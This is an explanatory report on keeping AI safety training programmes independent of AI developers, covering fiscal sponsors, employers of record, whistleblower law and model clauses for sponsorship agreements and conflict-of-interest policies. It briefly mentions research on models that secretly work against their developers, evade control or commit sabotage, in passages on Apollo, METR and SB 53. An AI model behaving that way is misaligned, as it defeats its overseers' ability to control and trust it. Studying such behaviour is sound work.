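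Setting up a separate legal body gives the organisers the most control but also the most work, because they need directors, accounts, insurance and payroll. Suppose this costs £60,000 a year whatever the size of the programme. A fiscal sponsor that charges 10% is then cheaper for any programme with a budget below £600,000. A separate body would be much cheaper for a programme as large as MATS, because 10% of its cash donations in 2025 would have been about $2.1 million.

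| | Ring-fenced unit | Neutral charity as sponsor | Own charity or non-profit company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | The company's shareholders; the unit has advisers at most | The charity's members or existing board | Whoever the programme's own rules name |
| Who controls the bank account? | The company | The charity; under the pre-approved grant model, the programme controls what it has received | The programme |
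| Who hires and dismisses? | The company | The charity, or the programme under the pre-approved grant model | The programme |
| Who owns the name and curriculum? | The company, unless a contract gives them to someone else | The charity, or usually the programme under the pre-approved grant model | The programme, if the old sponsor has handed them over |
| Who can close the programme? | The company | The charity, or the programme's own board under the pre-approved grant model | Its own board or members |

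### How MATS left its sponsor

MATS already had a neutral sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), when Conjecture housed its London participants. BERI is an American charity that gives free services to university groups working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI for MATS's third cohort, so Conjecture's grant for the London part was only about 11% of the foundation's money for that cohort. Having a charity as the programme's main legal home made little difference to where the London participants worked each day.

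BERI also employed the people who ran MATS. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on the charity's tax filing, lists Ryan Kidd as co-director of MATS, with pay of $149,845 in 2023. Cause IQ lists Christian Smith, another MATS director, among BERI's personnel. BERI could presumably have dismissed both, although nothing suggests it wanted to.

BERI isn't an AI developer, so MATS can't have left it to get away from one. MATS had probably outgrown the arrangement. It received about $6.2 million in cash donations in 2024, nearly as much as BERI's entire income of $7.3 million the year before. It had also moved away from the university work that BERI was set up to support. According to Open Philanthropy, its earlier grants supported BERI's collaboration with a Stanford group, but later ones, worth $2,641,368, supported a collaboration with AI Safety Support.

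The organisers seem to have prepared the new charity before they left. MATS has published a 2023 tax return on the short form for American charities with very little income. BERI then paid the new charity $1.5 million between January and June 2024.

### London after Conjecture

MATS and ARENA moved into the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre that opened in September 2023. Kidd and Smith, two of the people who ran MATS, were on LISA's founding team. Sixteen MATS participants worked there that autumn. LISA has also housed two other training programmes, LASR and Pivotal.

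LISA's history suggests how long a new body takes to set up. The founders registered its company on 19 June 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, and opened the office about three months later. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives 14 January 2025 as the date it registered as a charity, nearly 19 months after the company began. Organisers can therefore leave a developer within a few months if they are willing to operate as an ordinary non-profit company at first.

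A neutral charity can accept donations in the meantime. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $282,300 for "MATS London Ltd", with BERI as the receiving charity. MATS London Ltd may have been LISA's earlier name, since LISA's company changed its name in October 2023.

LISA's board also changed as it prepared to become a charity. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd* records that three members of the founding team, James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Smith, left the board on 25 July 2024, the same day the company adopted new governing articles. They may have left because English charities can't normally pay their trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees in 2026. The chair is a senior barrister, and the others include Kidd and Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR AI.

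Running a centre like this is expensive, and a neutral host can be less financially secure than the company it replaces. Open Philanthropy recommended £640,000 over two years for the shared office, then added £563,600 in 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). Most of this total of almost £2.5 million presumably paid for rent, staff and meals, which a programme needs wherever it is. In June 2024 LISA had five employees and only about £26,000 in the bank, although its total assets were over £500,000.

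ARENA's legal position is harder to establish. The programme had never depended entirely on Conjecture. Open Philanthropy made an $18,800 grant to support it in February 2023, and the grant to AI Safety Support that accompanied Conjecture's was worth $146,165, according to Open Philanthropy. From November 2023 the foundation made its grants in ARENA's own name, starting with £100,000. By 2025 the annual grant had reached £845,790, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025).

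None of these later grant notices identifies the legal body that received the money. ARENA may have had its own company by then, or another organisation may have held the money for it. That organisation could have been LISA, which planned to offer fiscal sponsorship. The notices show that Conjecture was no longer the named recipient, but they don't show who could dismiss ARENA's staff or close the course.

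### Did the conflict of interest cause the move?

Omega published its critique of Conjecture on 12 June 2023 and proposed a more neutral British sponsor. LISA's founders registered their company seven days later, and by the autumn both programmes had moved to an office that no developer owned. The timing suggests that the founders may have been responding to the critique, which was possible because registering a British company can take less than a day.

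Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave different reasons when they announced the centre. They wrote that London had many capable people who could not or would not move to California, a government interested in AI safety, and no other office solely for people in the field. They also wanted to spare new groups the work of setting up legal structures. They did not mention conflicts of interest or the critique. Researchers affiliated with Conjecture also used the new office, which doesn't suggest a bitter separation.

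The grants suggest a more ordinary explanation. Each Open Philanthropy grant to Conjecture for housing MATS covered one cohort, and MATS moved when the next cohort came to London. The founders had probably also been planning the centre for more than a week.

The announcement was partly an appeal for members and donors, which was a good reason to leave out any quarrel with a former host. At least one commenter on Omega's post had wanted to separate MATS from Conjecture. Concern about the company may have contributed to the move, but the evidence shows only that the move followed the critique.

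### The terms of a clean transfer

A programme that registers a new legal body may still have to move its money, staff contracts, teaching materials and records from its old sponsor. BERI, for example, sent MATS $1,000 on 29 January 2024, $499,000 four days later, and $500,000 in each of May and June. The first payment looks like a test of the new account. MATS lists all four as donations and does not say whether they were unspent grants.

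Paying in instalments does little harm between two friendly charities, but a developer that still owed the programme $1 million in February would have had leverage over it until June. Organisers who leave a developer should therefore ask for the whole balance by a fixed date. In the earlier example of a course that spends £30,000 a month, the sponsor holds £180,000 halfway through the year. If the organisers then give three months' notice, £90,000 will be left to transfer. The foundation has to agree to the transfer, because its grant was to the sponsor, and it may want the money back before it pays the new body. In that case, the organisers would need another way to pay salaries for a few weeks.

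British employment rules often transfer staff automatically, on their existing terms, when their work moves to a new employer. But to keep a teacher whose work visa depends on the company, the new employer needs its own licence to sponsor visas. In the United States, staff usually need new contracts and would be wise to sign them before resigning.

The curriculum may be the hardest thing for organisers to take with them to a separate legal body. Under British law, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their job. If a developer employed the people who wrote a course, it probably owns the exercises and slides, and the organisers need it to sign over the copyright. Permission to use the material is less secure, because the developer may be able to withdraw it. The organisers also need the programme's name, web address, recordings and mailing list.

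The programme's records include applications, interview notes and complaints. A developer that kept copies would have details of hundreds of promising engineers, and perhaps a record of who had complained about the company. The transfer agreement should require the developer to delete its copies, except those it must keep by law. The organisers should also tell applicants who now holds their data.

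A developer that can end its sponsorship with 30 days' notice can stop a ten-week course in the middle, so the organisers might insist that no notice period ends before the current participants finish. The organisers would do best to settle all these terms when the sponsorship begins, because by the time they want to leave, the developer has the curriculum and the money, and could demand a non-disparagement clause in return for them.

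### What a new legal home leaves in place

After a clean transfer, the developer can no longer dismiss the director, block a payment or close the course. The director can invite a critic of the developer to lecture without risking next month's salary. This is a large gain for the organisers, and participants also benefit if they hear from speakers the director would otherwise have left out.

A separate legal body makes less difference to a participant who wants to work for the developer, because that company may still supply the mentors and do the hiring, as at MATS.

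LISA is close to the developers in several ways. Fox and colleagues list the major AI companies' London offices first among the city's advantages. They report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired people from the centre, and they regard helping residents find safety jobs in industry as part of its mission. People affiliated with Anthropic have worked in the building, so a newcomer drafting a criticism of the company might have lunch with one of its researchers. That could make the newcomer more cautious, but the researcher could also catch a mistake before publication.

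Programmes also come to depend on their new host. Henry Sleight, MATS's only staff member in London at the time, wrote in a testimonial for LISA that the autumn 2023 cohort "would not have been possible" without it. LISA chooses its residents and charges most of them for their desks, so it could refuse a programme or raise its rent. If a developer became one of LISA's main donors, the developer might gain some influence over every course in the building without sponsoring any of them.

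Shared directors can make a programme more secure but less independent. MATS's *Ryan Kidd* describes Kidd as both co-executive director of MATS and a board member of LISA. LISA is therefore unlikely to evict MATS without good reason, but Kidd has a conflict of loyalty whenever LISA's board discusses what MATS should pay. Neither organisation is an AI developer, so this conflict is unlikely to discourage anyone from criticising AI developers.

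Both programmes also still need their grants renewed. ARENA's annual grant grew more than eightfold between late 2023 and 2025, so its organisers now have far more to lose if they displease their main funder.

### When the developer controls the new body

A programme can have its own name, bank account and contracts and still be under a developer's control. MATS's British company is a harmless example of a separate legal body controlled by another organisation. It has a single member, MATS's American charity, instead of shareholders. A majority of members can remove a British company's directors, so the charity can replace the entire board by itself. That makes sense when the two organisations are one programme in two countries.

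A new company whose only member was an AI developer would employ the staff, hold the money and own the curriculum, so three of the five questions would have the same answers as for a fully independent programme. But the developer could replace the company's directors, who could then replace the programme's director or close the course. The programme would therefore still be under the sponsor's control and wouldn't be legally separate in the full sense.

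Charitable status would partly protect a programme's independence. Trustees must pursue the charity's purposes even if the member that appointed them wants something else. If the charity closes, its remaining money must go to similar purposes, so the developer could not take it for its own business. An outspoken director would have less protection, because trustees might honestly believe that annoying the programme's main supporter was bad for the students.

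A developer with two of seven board seats has less power, since the other five members can outvote it. Its representatives would still hear about a critical speaker or research project in advance, and could mention that the company's mentors might not return. EleutherAI had a milder version of this problem when the founder of its former sponsor joined the board of its new nonprofit. Even a developer with one seat or none can keep control if the articles require its consent for the annual budget or the choice of director.

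An applicant judging a programme's independence should therefore find out who can remove most of the board, who can change the rule on removal, and whose consent the board needs. MATS publishes its American bylaws and its British company's articles, so anyone can check these points for MATS.

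## What does an employer of record change?

A company can stop paying critics it employs. An employer of record seems to solve this problem by becoming the legal employer of people whose work another organisation directs. Omega recommended one for MATS and ARENA in 2023, and Anthropic has since employed its own fellows through a third party. How much this protects a critic depends on who directs the work and who pays for it.

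### Three parties and two contracts

The worker signs an employment contract with the employer of record, which signs a service agreement with the client, the organisation that wants the work done. The client usually chooses the worker and sets the salary. Each month the client pays the employer of record enough to cover the salary, the employer's taxes, any pension contributions and a fee. The employer of record deducts income tax from the salary and pays the worker the rest. The client sets the tasks and judges the results.

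When a client no longer wants a worker, it tells the employer of record, which then ends the employment. In Britain, the employer of record must normally give notice and, if the worker has been employed long enough, have a fair reason. In most of the United States, it can usually dismiss the worker at once. The client can't formally dismiss the worker itself, but the employer of record has little reason to keep someone on once nobody is paying for them.

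Suppose the service costs £500 per person a month. The programme would then pay £24,000 a year in fees for the four staff in the earlier example, who earn £180,000 between them. It would also cover about £24,000 in employer's national insurance, but any other British employer would owe roughly the same. With ten staff, the fees would reach £60,000 a year, and the programme would probably do better to run its own payroll.

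### A programme with no British employer

Omega named Deel and Remote, two firms that employ people on behalf of clients in many countries. Deel's *How UK founders can hire internationally* advertises the service to British companies hiring abroad as an alternative to setting up a local entity. MATS, an American project, would have used it to employ the staff it needed in London. Its organisers could have set up a British company, but managing a payroll and a pension scheme is a lot of work for a course that may run only once.

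An employer of record doesn't replace a fiscal sponsor, because someone must still hold the grant, sign the service agreement and pay the invoices. In the earlier example, the half of the budget not spent on staff would pass through the grant-holder as before. An employer of record may not cover participants, since programmes such as MATS pay them a grant instead of a wage.

An employer of record could have worked for MATS because BERI, its American sponsor, could have been the client. ARENA would have needed a client other than Conjecture, perhaps AI Safety Support, which already had a grant for the programme. If Conjecture had kept the grant and become the client, little would have changed except the organisers' formal employer, because Conjecture could still have asked the employer of record to dismiss an outspoken organiser.

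If the employer of record's client is neutral, the developer has no part in anyone's employment. The programme's managers or its fiscal sponsor could still punish a member of staff for criticising the developer, but neither sells AI models. The developer could only withdraw its mentors or refuse to hire the critic later.

### When the developer directs the fellows

Anthropic's fellowship uses third-party employment differently, because Anthropic both pays for the programme and supplies the mentors. In the 2025 US round, an outside talent partner employed the fellows and could dismiss them, while Anthropic presumably could not dismiss them directly.

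Anthropic could part with a fellow more simply, however, by not extending the fellowship. The 2025 programme lasted about two months, and Anthropic offered a possible four-month extension "based on how well the collaboration is going". At $2,100 a week, the extension was worth about $36,000. A fellow who annoyed the company in the first two months could have lost that money without being dismissed. There is no evidence that Anthropic used extensions in this way, and a company has good reasons not to extend a project that is going badly. But a fellow who did not get an extension would have found it hard to tell why.

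By 2026 fellows had a full four months from the start, with an extension still possible. They therefore have longer before they need the company's approval again, which probably helps a potential critic more than a different employer would.

### Claude Corps

Anthropic has published a much clearer division of roles for Claude Corps, a programme unrelated to alignment research. It places early-career workers in American nonprofits for a year to help the nonprofits use Claude. Anthropic committed an initial $150 million and plans to support 1,000 fellows. About 100 were due to start in October 2026. At $85,000 each, salaries alone for all 1,000 would total $85 million.

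According to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, Anthropic funds the programme and leads its strategy. CodePath, an education nonprofit, is the employer of record. Social Finance, another nonprofit, administers the philanthropic money. The host organisation directs the fellow's daily work and owns whatever the fellow builds. Each host signs a separate agreement with each of the three partners, so it knows which one to approach about a problem.

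A host that is unhappy with a fellow must go to CodePath, which handles conduct, performance and the end of a placement. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, CodePath has the "final word on employment matters". CodePath may then find the fellow another host, so the fellow can lose the placement and keep the job. An ordinary employer of record doesn't offer this protection.

Suppose a fellow at a housing charity publishes a post about how often Claude misreads inspection reports. The charity might object, since every host must be a Claude customer, and it could ask CodePath to move the fellow. Anthropic can't dismiss the fellow, but it pays CodePath for all the salaries and could take the programme elsewhere. CodePath therefore has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, and the fellow wants a reference from CodePath at the end of the year.

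Fellows also owe duties of confidentiality during and after the year, and a host may ask them to sign its own agreement. These duties would probably cover the charity's reports but not a general opinion of Claude. Neither guide has a rule about criticising Anthropic.

| | Independent programme using an employer of record | Anthropic fellowship, 2025 American terms | Claude Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
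| Who pays the bill? | The programme's grant-holder | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who is the legal employer? | The employer of record | An unnamed talent partner | CodePath |
| Who directs the work? | The programme | Anthropic's mentors | The host nonprofit |
| Who can end the job? | The employer of record, usually at the client's request | The talent partner; Anthropic could also decline to extend | CodePath, which may find another host instead |
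| How could the developer penalise a critic? | Withdraw mentors or refuse a later job | End the collaboration, decline to extend it or refuse a later job | Put pressure on CodePath or refuse a later job |

### Does SB 53 cover a fellow?

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract to prevent the employee from making them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than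 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The law gives the employees it covers strong protection. An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the penalty. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

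A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify who the employer must be. A fellow on a talent partner's payroll could argue that they are an employee, that they do this kind of work, and that the law requires courts to interpret it liberally.

A court that considered the bill's history, however, would probably decide that the law protects only a developer's own employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes a version that protected contractors as well as employees. That version also banned developers from gagging outside organisations that helped them manage catastrophic risks, or those organisations' staff. By September legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and the committee listed "Removal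 of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. The fellow might answer that the developer was in practice a joint employer because its mentors directed the work, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

Most fellows would also fail the second half of the definition, so SB 53 would not have covered them even if the developer had employed them directly. Someone who studies the inner workings of an open model for four months is not responsible for managing the risk of an incident at Anthropic. A fellow who tests whether Anthropic's models evade control would have a better case.

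### California's general whistleblower law

SB 53 leaves an older and broader law in place for everyone else. *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024) forbids employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, by the employer or anyone else, to a government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate it. A fellow who had reason to believe that a large developer was ignoring its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, could report this to the Attorney General. If the talent partner dismissed the fellow for the report, the fellow could sue it.

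Suing the developer would be harder. The general law extends to a "client employer", a company that uses workers supplied by another firm. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* explains that the term covers businesses with at least 25 employees that use at least a handful of supplied workers. Anthropic is easily large enough, but two limits might exclude its fellows.

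The first limit concerns the kind of worker. In the copy on Casemine, a legal database, the definition excludes professional employees who are exempt from overtime pay, and a salaried researcher may well be one. The second limit is that the work must take place at the client's own "premises or worksite". In the Ninth Circuit's *Morales-Garcia v. Better Produce, Inc* (2023), workers sued growers and the companies that marketed the produce. The court held that the marketers were not liable as client employers because the work fell outside their usual course of business, a term that the statute ties to the client's premises or worksite.

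Anthropic's fellows work remotely or in shared offices, such as Constellation's in Berkeley. A fellow could point out that the 2025 posting called the Berkeley office "the shared workspace we've secured for our Fellows", which makes it sound more like Anthropic's worksite. They could also argue that the whistleblower law borrows only the paragraph that defines a client employer, and that the limits on workers and premises are in separate paragraphs. But the borrowed definition uses terms that those paragraphs explain, so a court might apply the limits anyway. Finally, they could argue that the whistleblower law's list of employers is not exhaustive, because it "includes, but is not limited to" client employers. These arguments are plausible, but a fellow could not safely rely on any of them when deciding whether to make a report.

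Federal law is clearer in one narrow area. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against shareholders, and CalChamber's *whistleblower protections* notes that the US Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors. A contractor's employee who reported that Alphabet had misled its investors about safety could therefore have a claim. Someone whose concern was about public safety but unrelated to investors would not be helped.

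### Agency workers in Britain

British law gives a fellow in London a better chance against the developer. Its whistleblower rules define "worker" to include people whom a third party introduces or supplies. The organisation they work for can count as their employer if it "substantially determined" the terms of their work.

The leading case is *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, decided by the Employment Appeal Tribunal in 2016. An agency, Tascor, employed a nurse who worked at a centre for victims of sexual assault. Tascor's contract with the nurse covered pay, holidays and discipline. The hospital trust that ran the centre gave the nurse a second, honorary contract, which named a supervisor and let the trust end the appointment. The nurse left the centre when Tascor's client no longer wanted them there, and claimed that the trust had punished them for making disclosures.

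A lower tribunal threw out the nurse's claim because the trust had set only a minority of the terms. The appeal judge ruled that the tribunal should have asked whether the worker or other people set the terms, and that the agency and the trust could both be the employer. The case went to a new tribunal to decide whether the trust had set enough of the terms. England, who represented the nurse, notes in *The reach of whistleblowing protection and definition of ‘worker’* that a Court of Appeal judge later agreed that employment by one body doesn't rule out a claim against the other.

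Anthropic probably determines enough of its British fellows' terms to meet this test. In its recruitment notice for the 2026 cohorts, it set the stipend, the 40-hour week and the four-month term, and fellows work on projects within the company's research priorities. British law also protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the worker is not responsible for managing the risk.

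But the company could argue that fellows are outside collaborators who work for themselves. It could also argue that nobody supplied them, because an agency usually finds a worker for its client, whereas a client of an employer of record often finds the worker first and then sends them to that firm. The nurse's case didn't test the second argument, because both sides accepted that the agency had supplied the nurse.

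### Criticism that isn't whistleblowing

Most criticism of a developer falls outside all these laws, whoever the employer is. If a Conjecture employee had written Omega's post under their own name, a whistleblower law would have given them little protection, because they would mostly have been giving an opinion of the company, not reporting a crime or a danger to the proper authority.

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not a blog post or an interview with a journalist. British law allows wider disclosure only under strict conditions. A fellow who thinks that a developer released a model too early but broke no law would usually have to rely on the developer's tolerance if they said so publicly.

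Even a protected report may harm a fellow's chances of being hired. A fellow who made one and then got no job offer would struggle to show that the report had contributed to the decision, because most fellows get no offer.

An employer of record is therefore a clear gain for the organisers of an independent programme, provided that the developer is not the client. They no longer depend on the developer for their salaries, and they have little need for employment rights against a company that doesn't direct their work. The arrangement is less attractive for a developer's own fellows, especially in California. The developer no longer runs the payroll, but it still supplies the money and decides whom to keep. If it punishes a fellow for reporting a breach of the law, the fellow may have to argue about overtime rules and who controls an office in Berkeley before a court will consider the retaliation.

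## What should a sponsorship agreement and a conflict-of-interest policy say?

Whistleblower law leaves most public criticism unprotected, so a programme that wants its participants to speak freely has to protect them in writing. It needs a sponsorship agreement, which is a contract that binds the company, and a conflict-of-interest policy, which binds the programme's own board, staff and mentors. The agreement alone would not stop the programme's director from quietly steering fellows away from awkward topics, and even a scrupulous director could do little if the agreement let the company block papers.

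Fellows don't normally sign the sponsorship agreement, so it should name them as people who may enforce it, which English law allows. If the programme is still a unit of the company, the foundation's grant agreement should include the same terms. The conflict-of-interest policy will bind a mentor who works for the company only if the mentor agrees to it before taking a fellow.

### Freedom to publish and limits on review

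The basic principle is that researchers alone decide whether to publish, whatever their sponsors think. CEVR, a research centre at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, sets this out for its own researchers in its *Statement of Independence*.

A company that shares internal information will want some exceptions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are reasonable, but a loosely worded exception would also cover anything embarrassing.

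The best recent examples of how to word a sponsorship agreement come from embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer to check its safety work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

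OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November, including the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the lab's terms in unusual detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

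| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the company remove? | Sensitive information in set categories | It can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence |
| What else limits the report? | Anthropic decides what falls within the categories | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
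| Can the evaluator tell readers? | Yes, in a review METR published in November | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Yes, including when OpenAI declines to confirm something |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for criticism of a company's conduct, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker.

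Terms like these leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on what it removed.

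The right to mention a redaction matters because readers otherwise can't tell a thin argument from one that has lost its evidence, and it is best to use it every time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. The companies also received a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not for approval, which is a good model for a fellowship.

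Evaluators have lawyers, other donors and a public reputation, so they can bargain harder than a newcomer can. But fellows seldom need the company's secrets, so its right of review should cover only work that uses information it gave them in confidence:

> Fellows may publish any research or opinion, including criticism of the company. If a draft uses the company's confidential information, the company may read it 14 days before publication. It may require the fellow to remove trade secrets, personal data, remarks that staff made in confidence and details that would help an attacker. If the company does not reply within 14 days, the fellow may publish. The fellow may always say that the company had something removed and whether this affects the conclusions.

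This stops the company from blocking a paper outright. It should also encourage fellows to start projects they would otherwise expect a reviewer to refuse. The deadline matters most in a short programme, since taking two months to reply to a fellow on a four-month placement is in practice a refusal.

The parties also need someone to settle disputes about what is confidential. Transluce can take its disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's independent Safety and Security Committee. A programme could appoint an outside academic to read the disputed passages. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the full version and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. A similar check would benefit a fellow's readers.

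Organisers should get all of this in a signed agreement rather than rely on a public promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that outside researchers would have "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

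### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

A right to publish gives a fellow little protection if they later sign it away. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, May 2024) that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary.

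Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of the article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told most former employees that it would not hold them to it.

If Altman was right, OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but people deciding whether to sign couldn't know that. At least one former employee who signed had assumed that OpenAI didn't really mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. Others had to weigh a small chance of a very large loss. The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders who noticed that former employees were saying little couldn't know that many had signed a promise not to criticise the company.

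These were employees with valuable shares, and no comparable clause in a fellowship contract has come to light. But a fellow also receives paperwork at the end, perhaps along with a final payment or a job offer, so a ban has to cover documents that don't exist yet:

> The company will not ask any applicant, fellow or member of staff to promise not to criticise it, before, during or after the programme. It will not enforce any such promise they have already made. Anyone may disclose the terms they were offered.

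The ban should cover the organisers too, who may face such a demand when they ask the company to hand over the curriculum.

### Selection, money and retaliation

Some companies have a good reason to vet people who come into their offices. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In a training programme, a general right of approval would let the company keep out its critics before the first day. The agreement can allow for security without going that far:

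> An admissions panel that includes no current employees of the company chooses the participants. Company mentors may choose whom they supervise, but may not exclude anyone from the programme. The company may refuse someone access to its offices only for a security reason, which it must give to the panel in writing.

Critics could still choose not to apply. Those who apply but are not picked by a company mentor will need an independent one, so the clause works only if the programme has enough independent mentors.

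Money committed in advance mainly protects the organisers. If the company pays for a whole cohort before it starts, a director can invite a critic in week three without risking the salaries for week eight. The director will still worry about the following year. A two-year commitment helps with this, as does a fixed date for the decision on renewal, because a company that withdraws in anger after one lecture then has to wait, and may calm down. A suitable clause is short:

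> The company will pay the full cost of each cohort before the cohort begins. The company may not reduce, delay or reclaim the money because of anything staff, speakers or participants have said.

Participants need protection from retaliation as well, and standard charity policies may not provide it. Matter's *Whistleblower Policy* (2016), from an American charity with no connection to AI, is typical in protecting any "director, officer or employee" who reports a breach of its code of conduct in good faith. A fellow who receives a grant instead of a wage is none of these, and a blog post isn't a report of a breach. MATS publishes a whistleblower policy, so applicants there can check whom it covers. A fellowship's clause should name the people and penalties it has in mind:

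> The company will not end a placement, stop a stipend, withdraw computing, withhold a reference or refuse an extension because an applicant, fellow or former fellow has criticised it. If it does any of these things within six months of the criticism, it must give the independent adviser its reasons in writing.

The independent adviser is the outside complaints channel, perhaps a university ombudsman or a retired judge. Fellows should be able to write to this person without going through their mentor, the programme's director or anyone the company employs. The programme should pay the adviser in advance for a fixed term, so that an unwelcome ruling doesn't cost the adviser the next one. The adviser also needs a way to act if the company ignores a ruling:

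> Anyone in the programme may complain in confidence to the independent adviser. The company and the programme must reply within 14 days. If either does not comply, the adviser may publish the finding without naming the person who complained.

Hiring is the hardest part to cover, because a company that promises not to reject fellows for criticising it can always give another reason for rejecting them. The company could let the adviser look at the files of rejected fellows who had criticised it, and publish the number of critics it had hired once there were enough to keep them anonymous. These figures might reassure later fellows more than the promise would.

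### What the conflict-of-interest policy adds

The programme's own conflict-of-interest policy covers decisions that the company never sees, such as who speaks, which projects go ahead and who gets an extension. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers disclose their interests and the university reviews them and decides whether it can manage a conflict or must eliminate it.

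Many conflict-of-interest policies cover only people who hold a formal position. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, applies its *Conflicts of Interest* policy (2026) to directors, officers and employees. In a training programme, visiting mentors often have the strongest ties to a developer, so the programme's policy has to cover them explicitly.

The conflict-of-interest policy also has to cover ongoing conflicts, which Open Philanthropy distinguishes from situational ones, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event. Recusal, where a person steps aside from a decision, works well for situational conflicts. But a director whose whole salary comes from the sponsor would have to step aside from a large part of the job. It is simpler to give those decisions permanently to someone else, for example by letting a committee of outsiders choose a fixed number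 of the speakers.

Apollo Research, which developers pay, set out such rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under these rules, it generally charges the market price, but won't accept pay that depends on the result or separate grants from companies it evaluates. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. The ban on separate grants would be useful for a training programme's staff, since a director could otherwise accept a consulting fee from the developer whose fellows they supervise.

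*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's test for harder cases. METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the work, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

The test is useful because it applies to a particular piece of work. Suppose an Anthropic employee supervises a fellow's paper on Anthropic's models. If the paper finds that the models are safe, many readers would trust it less on learning who the supervisor was. If it finds a serious flaw, they might trust it more, because the supervisor had no obvious motive to invent one. In the first case, the programme could ask an outside researcher to check the paper. In the second, disclosing the tie could be enough.

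The weakness is that insiders have to imagine what an outsider would think. Bak-Coleman doubts that METR and similar groups would pass their own test, given how often people and money move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Gyges makes a similar point about personal ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation's research centre. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Applying those rules to a training programme might leave it without any expert mentors, but the objection is still a reason to ask real outsiders what they think.

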